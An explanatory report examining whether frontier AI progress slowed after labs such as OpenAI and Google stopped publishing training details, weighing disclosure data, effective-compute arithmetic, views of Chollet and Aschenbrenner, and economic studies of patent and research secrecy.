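# Did frontier AI progress slow after labs stopped publishing model details?

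## What labs stopped publishing, and what a slowdown would mean

Large language models are programs that learn to predict what comes next in a text by training on enormous amounts of writing. With enough of this training and some further tuning, they can answer questions and write software. A few companies, called labs, build the strongest models. The leading labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose main AI group is Google DeepMind. The frontier is the best performance of any model released by a given date.

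Until about 2022, a lab that advanced the frontier usually published a paper explaining how, and competitors and academics built on it. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and disclosed almost nothing about how it was made, and most of its rivals soon became just as secretive. Researchers generally make more progress when they can use one another's results, so it is reasonable to suspect that this change slowed AI down, though the models have improved enough since then to make that doubtful. The answer depends on what the labs withheld and, even more, on what counts as a slowdown.

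### The GPT-3 paper and the GPT-4 report

To copy a model, a competitor needs to know its architecture, number of parameters, training data and training compute. The architecture is the arrangement of the calculations inside the model. Nearly all current models use some version of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers count training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in the training run.

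*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes the model and its training in detail. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. The paper lists the layer counts, batch sizes and learning rates of eight models, from 125 million parameters up to the full GPT-3. OpenAI trained them all on 300 billion tokens, so readers could see how performance changed with size alone. A filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 60% of the training mix, a second web collection 22%, two collections of books 8% each and Wikipedia 3%. During training, OpenAI went through the Wikipedia text 3.4 times but used less than half of the Common Crawl text. Brown and colleagues also reported that a bug in their filter had left some test questions in the training text, and that retraining would have cost too much. The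 paper had gaps, such as describing the books only as internet-based collections, but a well-funded competitor could have started work from it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has one paragraph on how the company built the model. GPT-4 is a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token. OpenAI then tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that steers a model towards answers people prefer. OpenAI gave no further details, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

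| | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | GPT-4 report, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Architecture | Layers, widths and attention pattern for eight models | A transformer; nothing more |
| Training data | Five datasets, with sizes and shares | Public and licensed data; no sizes or shares |
| Training compute | Plotted for each model, with the method in an appendix | Withheld |
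| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips on a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training settings | Batch size and learning rate for each model | Withheld |

OpenAI mostly published exam scores, benchmark scores and a long account of risks. One technical section reveals more about the new policy than about the model. To show that it could predict GPT-4's performance before training it, OpenAI trained much smaller models, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c. Here L is the loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token), C is training compute, and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. But the chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how many operations it took to train any of the models.

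Outsiders still tried to estimate GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a survey written within weeks of the release, worked backwards from that chart. If GPT-4 followed the older published scaling laws, it would have about 17 trillion parameters and need about 28 trillion training tokens, some 60 times what had been available for GPT-3. If it was instead a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens looked more realistic. The two parameter estimates differ about fifteenfold, whereas OpenAI had stated GPT-3's parameter count in the abstract of that model's paper.

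OpenAI said it withheld details of GPT-4 partly because of competition. That reason makes sense only if the details would have helped competitors, so if OpenAI was sincere, withholding them set some competitors back. But this may not have slowed progress at the frontier. A rival who copies GPT-4 has only reached the frontier, and copying speeds up progress there only if it lets someone go beyond GPT-4 sooner. OpenAI did grant that openness had "scientific value", and it planned to show further details to third parties who could advise on how to weigh that value against its reasons for secrecy, but it didn't estimate how large the value was.

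### A gradual change

Much of what follows uses March 2023 as a convenient cutoff, but the labs did not all stop sharing model details at once. OpenAI never released the weights (trained parameters) of GPT-3. *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023), a review of the technology, describes how people who wanted to use the model had to apply for limited access through a cloud service. In 2020, outside researchers could therefore read how GPT-3 was built but could not examine the model's internals.

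Labs kept publishing training details through 2022. That June, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) listed parameters, training tokens and training compute for GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, along with the size and compute of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. Gopher and Chinchilla show how publishing such details can help the field. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 325 billion tokens. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters and trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, and it was the better model despite using nearly the same compute. DeepMind published the reasoning behind Chinchilla, so any lab that was building models too large for their data could learn to avoid doing so.

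Google began restricting what it published before GPT-4 came out. In February 2023 its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told his staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post story that Slashdot excerpted under the headline *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. His department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched three months earlier, prompted the change. Fox Business likewise reported, in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, that both companies planned to share less. In May 2023 Google released PaLM 2 without disclosing its size or the details of its architecture, though it had published both for PaLM a year earlier.

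ChatGPT's success made labs more secretive and also drew a rush of money and talent into the industry. Progress after early 2023 was influenced by both the secrecy and the new resources, so a simple comparison of before and after can't separate their effects.

The best-documented later restriction is Google DeepMind's. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that DeepMind had made it harder to publish. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, tougher vetting, and often a need to convince several colleagues before a paper could go out. One current researcher could not imagine the company publishing the 2017 transformer work today. These are anonymous accounts of an internal policy, but they agree with one another. A six-month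 embargo delays the spread of a method by about six months, whereas the reluctance three former researchers described, to share anything competitors could exploit, might keep a method inside the company indefinitely or until someone else found it. The policy's effect depends a good deal on how many papers were delayed and how many were withheld, and there is no public count of either.

### How much labs disclose now

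The longest-running attempt to measure disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of mostly academic researchers led from Stanford has compiled since 2023. The group scores each company on 100 indicators about its main foundation model, a category that includes large language models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average score of 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

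Those three scores are not directly comparable. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information, and new disclosures from previously scored companies account for much of that year's rise. For 2025 they rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. The list of companies also changed. Stricter scoring therefore explains part of the fall from 58 to 40, but some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

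The index also covers many topics that don't affect whether a competitor can build on a lab's methods, such as water use and whistleblower protection. IBM, which does not build frontier models, scores 95 points, far more than any other company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in a middle group of seven companies that averages 36. Wan and colleagues found that companies were least open about training data, training compute, and how people use the models and with what effects. OpenAI published details of its training data and compute in 2020 but left them out in 2023.

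The same index shows why openness shouldn't be equated with downloadable weights. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, three influential developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), average only 30 points. OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-3, explaining how it made the model but not releasing the parameters. The explanation probably matters more to whether progress slowed, because another lab needs it to improve its own next model, although engineers can also study a downloadable model.

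Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and made it open source for four. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as unreleased code, but by 2023 most developers of notable models were already withholding it. The largest reported parameter counts stay near one trillion for three years. Models may well have kept growing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer report parameter counts for several of their largest models.

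Together, these measures indicate that frontier labs disclose much less about data, compute and training than they did in 2020, and nothing suggests a return to earlier levels of disclosure. None of the measures shows how valuable the withheld methods were.

### What would count as a slowdown

When DeepMind's policy became public, the chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI startup, warned that it would stifle innovation (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Many people would agree, but the claim needs to be more specific before anyone can test it.

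In this report, "secrecy tax" means the progress lost because labs withhold methods that others could have built on. The tax is hypothetical and may turn out to be tiny. Its size is the gap, at a given date, between the actual frontier and the frontier that would exist if labs had kept publishing as they did up to 2022. Nobody can observe that second frontier, so every estimate of the tax rests on an argument about what would have happened if publication had continued.

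People who debate the subject often slide between three claims:

- The frontier advanced more slowly after early 2023 than it had before.
- The frontier advanced more slowly than it would have with continued publication.
- Each unit of research effort, such as a year of one researcher's work, produced less improvement than it used to.

Only the comparison with continued publication measures the secrecy tax. A chip shortage could have slowed the frontier relative to its own past even if there were no tax. Progress could also have sped up despite a large tax, if funding grew enough. Research effort may yield less simply because researchers found the easy improvements first, in which case publishing everything would not have restored the old yield.

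A little arithmetic makes the distinctions easier to hold on to. Researchers often summarise the inputs to a model in one quantity, effective compute:

E = A × C

Effective compute is training compute (C) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). A is how many times less compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance than in a base year. Suppose that in 2024 a lab can match GPT-3 with a tenth of the compute OpenAI used in 2020. With 2020 as the base year, A is 10. A 2024 training run of 10^25 FLOP then has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, because a developer using 2020 methods would have needed that much to get the same result. Separating A from C is useful here because secrecy should mainly affect A. A lab that does not know its rival's methods trains less efficiently, but it can still buy the same chips.

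Effective compute, E, is the product of A and C, so if A grows by a factor of a each year and C by a factor of c, E grows by a factor of (a × c)^t over t years. On a logarithmic scale the two rates add, which is why most charts of AI progress use one. The following numbers are invented to show how some of the claims can be true while others are false.

| | Yearly growth in A | Yearly growth in C | Yearly growth in E |
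|---|---|---|---|
| Before secrecy | 3× | 4× | 12× |
| After, with secrecy | 2× | 6× | 12× |
| After, had publication continued | 3× | 6× | 18× |

In this imaginary case, effective compute grows twelvefold a year both before and after the change, so the overall trend shows no slowdown. Yet efficiency is growing more slowly than it did, and effective compute is growing more slowly than it would have with publication. Faster growth in one input is masking a slowdown in another. Research has also become less productive. The yearly gain in efficiency, measured in logarithms, has fallen by more than a third. If the labs employ as many researchers as before, the gain per researcher has fallen by the same proportion, and if they have hired more, it has fallen further.

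The tax also has a size in time, which is easier to picture than a ratio of effective compute. Write a′ for the growth in efficiency under secrecy. After t years, the world with secrecy lags the world with publication by

t × ln(a / a′) / ln(a × c)

years. With the table's figures and three years of secrecy, the lag comes to 0.42 years, or about five months. So a cut in efficiency growth from threefold to twofold a year, which sounds drastic, costs five months out of thirty-six, because in this example compute is doing most of the work. The calculation assumes that compute would have grown just as fast with publication. If investors paid for some of those chips because labs could keep their discoveries private, the tax is smaller than the formula gives, and it could even be negative.

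Replacing the invented numbers with real ones is hard, partly because calculating A requires C, which is among the things the labs stopped reporting. The AI Index takes its figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. When a developer doesn't report training compute, Epoch estimates it from the hardware and how long it ran, or by counting operations from the architecture and the data. When it lacks the information for either method, it can infer compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute it knows, as Stanford HAI explains in a footnote. This fallback is sensible for most purposes but close to useless for measuring a secrecy tax, because it assumes that the new model is about as efficient as the models in the comparison. If secrecy had made a lab less efficient, its model would score lower than its compute warranted, and Epoch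 would underestimate the compute instead of detecting the lost efficiency.

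## The case that secrecy slowed the frontier

The case that secrecy slowed AI rests more on an argument about how research works than on measurements of AI models. New methods build on earlier ones, so when a lab hides a method, other researchers have less to build on. Economists have tested versions of this argument in other fields, where a law or a contract changed who could see or use a discovery, and have mostly found that restrictions reduced later work. It is less clear how well those findings apply to a handful of AI labs competing at the frontier.

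### A setback of five to ten years

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and worked at Google at the time, made the boldest claim about how much progress was lost. In *Francois Chollet*, an interview the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in June 2024, he said that OpenAI had "set back progress towards AGI by quite a few years", probably five to ten. Chollet uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can quickly master any new problem from very little data.

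Chollet argued that OpenAI slowed progress by causing a "complete closing down of frontier research publishing" and by setting off a burst of hype about large language models, which drew people and money away from everything else. He regards language models as an off-ramp on the road to AGI. In 2015 or 2016, he said, the field had about a thousandth as many people but moved faster because they were exploring more directions.

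Chollet's estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay covers both the end of publishing and the crowding of researchers into language models, and he didn't say how much each contributed. Only the end of publishing counts as secrecy. Researchers could have crowded into language models even if every paper had been published, and more might have done so if OpenAI had explained GPT-4 in full. Chollet spent most of the interview arguing that language models memorise more than they reason, so he may well blame the crowding for most of the delay. Five to ten years is therefore best read as an upper limit on the delay he would attribute to secrecy.

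It also has to be a forecast, because OpenAI had withheld its methods for only 15 months when he spoke, and 15 months of slower progress can't leave anyone five years behind. He presumably meant that AGI will arrive five to ten years later than it otherwise would. If AGI was ten years away with open publication, a five-year delay means progress runs at two-thirds of the open pace, and a ten-year delay means it runs at half.

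Much of the disagreement about Chollet's estimate is about how far more compute can substitute for better methods. Under the invented growth rates used earlier, algorithmic efficiency triples each year when labs publish, and training compute grows sixfold. To cut the overall pace to two-thirds, secrecy would have to reduce efficiency growth from 200% a year to about 14%. Even ending efficiency gains altogether would not halve the pace, because growth in compute alone would keep progress at 62% of the open pace. But Chollet doesn't believe that more compute brings AGI closer. If only better methods count, and secrecy slows their growth from threefold to twofold a year, progress that would have taken ten years takes almost 16, a delay within his range.

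In the interview, Patel described the view that labs could add reasoning to language models fairly easily, by using reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that reach correct answers. Chollet thought adding reasoning would be the hard part. Three months later, OpenAI released the first reasoning model, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. That weakens Chollet's claim that language models were a detour, but it doesn't affect what he said about publishing.

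Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, made an argument about publishing alone in the same interview. He and Chollet were launching a prize for ARC, Chollet's set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of grids. Knoop complained that neither OpenAI's GPT-4 paper nor Google's paper on its Gemini models gave technical details, although open sharing had produced transformers and language models. He thought the industry was betting on individual labs to make the next breakthrough, even though the wider research community had a better record.

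Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then chief scientist at Meta's FAIR lab, has made a similar argument. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun now has his own documentary* quotes him describing the AI race as a contest between open research and "the proprietary world", not between regions, and reports his view that real progress comes from open systems. If so, labs working in secret should fall behind. LeCun's employer had an interest in this argument, since Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, though Mark Zuckerberg had recently suggested that it might reconsider. LeCun also thinks the industry's focus on language models risks stalling progress, according to an NYU (2026) summary of his New York Times interview, but that concern, like Chollet's complaint about hype, is separate from secrecy.

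However, secrecy could slow the field a lot even if LeCun is wrong about which labs will win. A secretive lab can read everything its open competitors publish while they learn nothing from it, so it may well pull ahead. But when every leading lab is secretive, each has less to read, and the field as a whole progresses more slowly.

### How hidden methods slow research

The simplest way secrecy slows research is by causing labs to duplicate work. Suppose four labs can each test 100 ideas a year from the same pool of 400. If they publish, they can divide the pool and cover all of it. If they work in secret and each picks at random, together they will cover about 273 ideas, and nearly a third of their experiments will be repeats. Real labs probably do worse than random, because they hire people with similar training who find the same ideas promising. If all four start with the same 100 ideas,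 three-quarters of the experiments are repeats. Some repetition is useful as a check, but at the frontier it also uses up expensive compute.

Dead ends are particularly easy to repeat, because a competitor's new model hints that something worked but doesn't reveal what failed. Open publishing only partly helped. Chollet said that the big labs had tried ARC, got bad results and published nothing, and that people only publish positive results. Still, a full technical paper usually reports a few failures. The GPT-3 paper, for example, described a bug in OpenAI's data filter, which was a useful warning to anyone building a similar one.

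Secrecy also prevents researchers from combining ideas from different labs. If four labs each have ten private methods, there are 780 possible pairs, but only 180 are within a single lab. Nobody can try the other 600. Most of them are no doubt worthless, but researchers often can't tell which ones until somebody tries them.

People with small budgets can do some of this combining. At the time of the interview, one of the best approaches to ARC came from Jack Cole, who solved 35% of the puzzles using a model with 240 million parameters, about a seven-hundredth of the size of GPT-3. His method retrains the model slightly on each new puzzle, and Chollet said that without this step such models score only 1% or 2%. In January 2022, Knoop read a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. The results surprised him so much that he gave up his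 executive role at Zapier to work on AI. A lab with a stricter policy might not have published that paper. The ARC prize requires winners to release their solution or paper, which is meant to restore the older habit of sharing work and let the next year's entrants start from the best work so far.

Errors also last longer when outsiders can't check the work. If DeepMind had kept the reasoning behind Chinchilla to itself, other labs would have gone on wasting compute on oversized models until they noticed the problem themselves.

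Secrecy can greatly slow progress only if the delays it causes largely accumulate from one advance to the next. Suppose that a lab needs 12 months to turn the newest methods into better ones, and that secrecy makes it wait another six months to learn what a competitor has done. If every advance builds on a competitor's last one, each round takes 18 months instead of 12, and methods improve at two-thirds of the open pace for as long as the secrecy lasts. If each lab builds mainly on its own work, it lacks only the last six months of its competitors' improvements at any given time.

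The usual objection is that companies would do less research if they had to give away the results. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, worked through this trade-off with a simple model. A first researcher makes a discovery with probability p. A second researcher then tries to turn it into a product worth V and also succeeds with probability p. Each earns a wage w. Openness allows the second researcher to capture an amount ψ at the first one's expense, but it also raises A, the chance that the discovery reaches somebody who can take it further. The expected return on the first stage is

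pA(pV − ψ − w) − w

Here A depends on ψ. Differentiating shows that more openness raises the return on the original discovery when

A′/A > 1/(pV − ψ − w)

A lab benefits from publishing an idea if doing so raises the odds of finding the right successor by a larger percentage than it reduces the lab's share. When the lab already knows how to use the idea, those odds are high without publication, and secrecy makes commercial sense. If the lab doesn't see the idea's best use, the odds may be close to zero unless it publishes. The transformer is a plausible example of this second case. Google published it and OpenAI built GPT-3 on it, which was good for the field, though arguably not for Google.

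### Evidence from patents, genes and mice

Comparing secret inventions with public ones is a poor way to measure the harm secrecy does, because people tend to keep the important inventions secret. The better studies use a change in access that had nothing to do with how good the inventions were.

A change in American patent law provides a large natural experiment on disclosure. The US patent office used to keep applications confidential until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The American Inventor's Protection Act required it to publish most applications after 18 months if they were filed on or after 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the 18-month rule, which they thought would harm inventors and stifle the flow of new inventions. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022)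 studied 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003 that each had a European "twin" for the same invention. The European office already published applications after 18 months before the American change, so the twins served as the comparison group.

Relative to the twins, the American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, and those citations began 25% to 29% sooner. The law also seems to have reduced duplication. Overlap fell between very similar patents and rose between patents in more distant but related areas, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Companies whose patents had faced longer delays gained more from the change, and they raised their research spending by 4% for each additional 16 months or so of earlier publication. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that biomedical companies also licensed inventions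 about ten months sooner after the law took effect.

Hegde and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, because the European office was already publishing the same inventions. They estimate that inventions were published about two years earlier on average, though the version published in 2023 gives a year and a half. The effects were largest in fields where many applicants used a loophole that let them keep applications confidential if they gave up foreign protection. Publication therefore helped others most in the fields where inventors most wanted to avoid it, which is suggestive for AI.

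Wartime secrecy was much stricter. From July 1940 the US patent office could forbid applicants to disclose an invention, and a year later Congress set penalties of up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all the orders still in force, so an invention filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this difference by measuring how secret patents from each year fared relative to public ones of the same type and age, and then comparing the early years with the late ones.

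Among firms without wartime research contracts, the briefly secret patents of 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited at least once than the long-secret patents of 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such pattern, so the review process can't explain the difference. Most of the gap came from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and it faded after that. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. People seem to have skipped some of the work they would have done while the inventions were secret, though they did not forget the inventions for good.

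The effect is strongest for the chance of getting one or two citations, and Gross could not detect it at higher thresholds. Secrecy may therefore have hidden minor inventions while people still found the major ones. If the same is true of AI, secrecy may have done little to slow the frontier, since a few major methods probably account for much of the progress there.

Access to information matters even when nobody is hiding it. Before the internet, anyone who wanted to read American patents had to visit the patent office near Washington or one of its depository libraries. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) compared regions where a library opened after 1975 with similar regions, and found that local patenting rose by 8% to 20%. As they explained in an article for the Cato Institute, a new library changes only the access to information, while a new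 patent normally also gives its owner a monopoly, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In a working paper from the same project, Furman and colleagues (2018) found that inventors near the libraries drew on more distant and more varied patents, and that the advantage disappeared once the internet arrived.

Studies of mice and genes concern knowledge that scientists could see but not freely use. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice, Cre-lox and Onco. In 1998 and 1999 it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to relax its terms. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics who had needed a costly licence and had to report to DuPont every year now filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee. Murray and colleagues tracked citations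 to the papers that introduced some 2,000 kinds of mice. The agreements covered about a tenth of the mice, and the comparison group was mice made by other methods or with natural mutations.

Citations to papers on the newly accessible mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to the others, according to an early draft of the mouse study cited in *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012). Most of the additional citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited that mouse before, and their papers used more keywords that nobody had previously connected with it. Easier access therefore brought in new people with new questions. The published version of the study, *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, so easier access didn't discourage invention either.

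Williams's own study is about the human genome. In 2001 the company Celera released a draft genome, competing with the public Human Genome Project. Only Celera had sequenced about 1,700 of the genes. Anyone could look at the data, but a company that wanted to sell something based on it had to negotiate a licence. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 for some genes and 2003 for the rest. Williams compared Celera's genes with other genes, with the same genes after the restriction ended, and with one another by when it ended. Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

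The most revealing comparison is between genes released in 2002 and those released in 2003. Scientists published more about each group once it became free, and soon they were working on both at a similar rate. But knowledge about the later group didn't catch up during the period Williams studied, which is consistent with the permanent loss of a year's research.

Williams didn't measure whether the hope of profit sped up the original sequencing, but it may have. After Celera announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003. A restriction that slows the use of a discovery can also be part of the reason the discovery came early.

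### How far the results carry over to AI labs

All five studies find that better access led to more follow-on work. They differ in what had limited access and in who responded when it improved.

| Study | The barrier | Who did the additional work |
|---|---|---|
| Hegde and colleagues | Applications confidential for about two years longer on average | Other organisations; owners did not cite their own patents significantly more |
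| Gross | Disclosure illegal, for up to about five years | Firms other than the patent's owner, but only for patents from outside the war research effort |
| Furman and colleagues | Patents public, but hard to reach | Inventors near a new library |
| Murray and colleagues | Mice described in papers, but costly to use | Mostly researchers new to each mouse |
| Williams | Gene data visible, but with a licence needed for commercial use | Academic researchers and makers of genetic tests |

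Only the studies by Hegde and colleagues and by Gross are about hidden knowledge. The restrictions on genes and mice were almost the opposite of those on GPT-4, which people could pay to use but nobody outside OpenAI knew how to build.

A more serious problem is that outsiders did most of the additional work, while a few leading labs determine how fast the AI frontier advances. If a leading lab builds mostly on its own methods, it resembles the patent owners in the study by Hegde and colleagues, whose citations to their own work hardly changed. The leading labs' closest wartime counterparts are probably the contractors in the government's research effort. Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on later citations to those contractors' inventions. A likely reason is that contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. AI labs have no such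 arrangement, but their researchers change employers, and the knowledge they take with them may serve the same purpose.

Gross also noted that the types of technology with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Secrecy may therefore have had a limited effect on total invention, but there was no clean comparison group to test this.

Full publication would probably have produced fewer new competitors at the frontier than the mouse study suggests. After 1998, a laboratory needed only a form and a small fee to get a Cre-lox mouse, but someone who learned exactly how OpenAI trained GPT-4 would still need an enormous amount of compute to use the method. Publication might still have led many people to test improvements on small models, as Cole did, and the large labs could have adopted whatever worked.

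There are also reasons to think that secrecy slows progress more in AI than it did in wartime. Wartime orders covered about one patent in 25, so most inventors still had plenty of recent public work to build on. In AI, most leading labs became secretive within a few years of one another. Patents are also a rather poor way to learn how something works. Gross cites legal scholars who point out that patent lawyers have an incentive to disclose as little as possible. The GPT-3 paper was far more helpful than a patent, so AI researchers had more to lose when such papers stopped.

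None of the effect sizes can be converted directly into a slowdown at the frontier. A 15% rise in citations doesn't mean 15% faster progress, because citations count minor follow-ups along with major ones. A field might lose many small improvements with little effect on its progress, while losing one method as useful as the transformer could set it back years. The 4% rise in research spending is easier to interpret, but it measures effort, not results. These studies make it hard to believe that secrecy didn't slow progress at all. They don't support a figure as large as Chollet's, but they don't rule one out.

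### What the curves should show

If secrecy slowed the frontier, the first place to look is algorithmic efficiency, which should have grown more slowly after early 2023. The slowdown would probably have been gradual, over the next year or two, rather than sudden in March 2023, because labs had published detailed work through 2022 and competitors would have needed time to make full use of it.

The shape of a slowdown in efficiency growth would also indicate how secrecy caused it. If labs depend on one another's latest methods and the delays compound, efficiency should grow more slowly for as long as the secrecy lasts. At two-thirds of the open pace, methods would be one year behind after three years and two years behind after six. If methods leak out after a fixed delay and each lab builds mostly on its own work, efficiency growth should dip and then return to its old rate, leaving efficiency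 a few months behind its earlier trend. The genes that Celera held for an additional year roughly followed this second pattern.

If secrecy slowed progress, models trained with equal compute at different labs should also have become less similar, because each lab now relies on its own private methods rather than on the same published papers. Competitors should also have taken longer to match a new model. Progress should have slowed most in the areas where labs disclose least. Wan and colleagues found that training data was one of these areas, so methods for selecting and preparing data should have improved more slowly than model architectures, which outsiders can still examine in open-weight models.

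Benchmark scores are a weaker test because they reflect compute as well as methods. If scores rose clearly more slowly while compute kept growing at its old rate, that would be strong evidence that secrecy delayed progress. Steady or faster progress would be evidence against a delay as long as Chollet's estimate implies, unless compute had also grown much faster, but secrecy could still have caused a delay of a few months.

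## The case that secrecy cost little, and the case that the trends cannot tell

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI until 2024, agreed with Chollet that the leading labs had stopped publishing but expected rapid progress anyway. In March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, he predicted that the past year would prove "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time to come" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He was comparing that year with later ones, so he wasn't conceding that progress had slowed since 2022. As an employee, he could presumably see some of OpenAI's unreleased work, so his prediction deserves a little more weight than an outsider's guess.

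### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Three months later, in *Situational Awareness*, an essay on where AI was heading, Aschenbrenner (2024) projected that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold, until the end of 2027. Together, they would increase effective compute about tenfold a year. He separately counted gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model use tools or reason step by step.

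Aschenbrenner's main reason was that efficiency had grown steadily for a decade. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, researchers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about three each year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models from 2012 to 2023. He thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who expected the gains to stop suddenly.

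But almost all of that evidence comes from years when labs published. Aschenbrenner noted that ImageNet research was mostly public, and that the language-model estimate missed some recent gains because the leading labs no longer disclosed them. A trend from the open years is a good guide to what would have happened if labs had kept publishing, but it isn't evidence that progress continues at the same rate after they stop.

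His evidence from after March 2023 is about prices. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. About 14 months later, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which he rated close to GPT-4, cost 85 times less for input and 57 times less for output. He also estimated that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems, had fallen nearly a thousandfold in under two years. But he reached that figure by multiplying a 20-fold fall between Google's Minerva and GPT-4 by a 30-fold fall between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which makes 600. These figures are too rough to show whether the pace changed after GPT-4. Prices also depend on profit margins and on tricks for running models cheaply, and the cost of matching an old level of performance may be a poor guide to how fast labs reach new ones.

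Aschenbrenner's forecast could hold even if secrecy slowed progress considerably. His best guess was a hundredfold gain in efficiency over the four years after GPT-4, but his range ran from tenfold to a thousandfold. If continued publication would have produced a hundredfold gain and the labs achieve only tenfold, the result would still fall within his range. With compute growing as he expected, the labs would then end the four years a full year behind where publication would have put them.

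A better argument that secrecy slowed progress only a little is that people outside the labs no longer contribute much. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that nearly all frontier algorithmic progress was now happening inside labs and that academia was "surprisingly irrelevant". If so, the frontier loses little when academics can't read about the labs' methods. Stanford HAI counted 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia, which fits his claim, although a count of models doesn't show where the ideas in them came from.

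Aschenbrenner also thought the labs kept their secrets badly. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, and a spy could learn them at a San Francisco party or by looking through office windows. He wanted much tighter security, and pointed to trading firms that protect secrets an employee could pass on in an hour. He thought that with such security, American labs' methods could give them an advantage over Chinese labs equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute.

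That is a lot of knowledge for one lab to withhold from another, but the effect on the frontier depends on how much the leading labs' secrets overlap. Suppose two labs each have private methods worth a factor of ten. If they have found the same methods, neither would gain anything from publication. If the methods are all different and their benefits multiply, each lab would gain another factor of ten, or about a year of progress at Aschenbrenner's rates.

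He expected the labs' approaches to diverge, with some labs getting stuck while others raced ahead. Wider differences could move the frontier forward even if the average lab fell back, because the leading lab sets the frontier. If three equally capable labs make progress that varies at random, following a normal distribution, the leader will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations ahead of the mean. If secrecy set the average lab back by two months but widened the standard deviation from two months to five, the leader would be about half a month further on than with publication. The figures in months are invented, and the gain might not last, because the other labs couldn't build on the leader's lucky discoveries.

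His related forecast that open-weight models would struggle to compete once the best methods became proprietary has done badly. In a forum post written partly with AI, Edison (2026) scored the predictions in *Situational Awareness* after two years, graded this one wrong, and put leading open-weight models three to six months behind. Other developers either learned these methods or found their own.

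### Paying for research with exclusive methods

Aschenbrenner expected efficiency gains to become harder to find, but he also expected labs to spend far more looking for them. He thought a method that cut compute needs threefold would be worth tens of billions of dollars, given the cost of training clusters. A lab that had planned to spend $30 billion on a cluster could get the same model for $10 billion, or a much better one for the original price.

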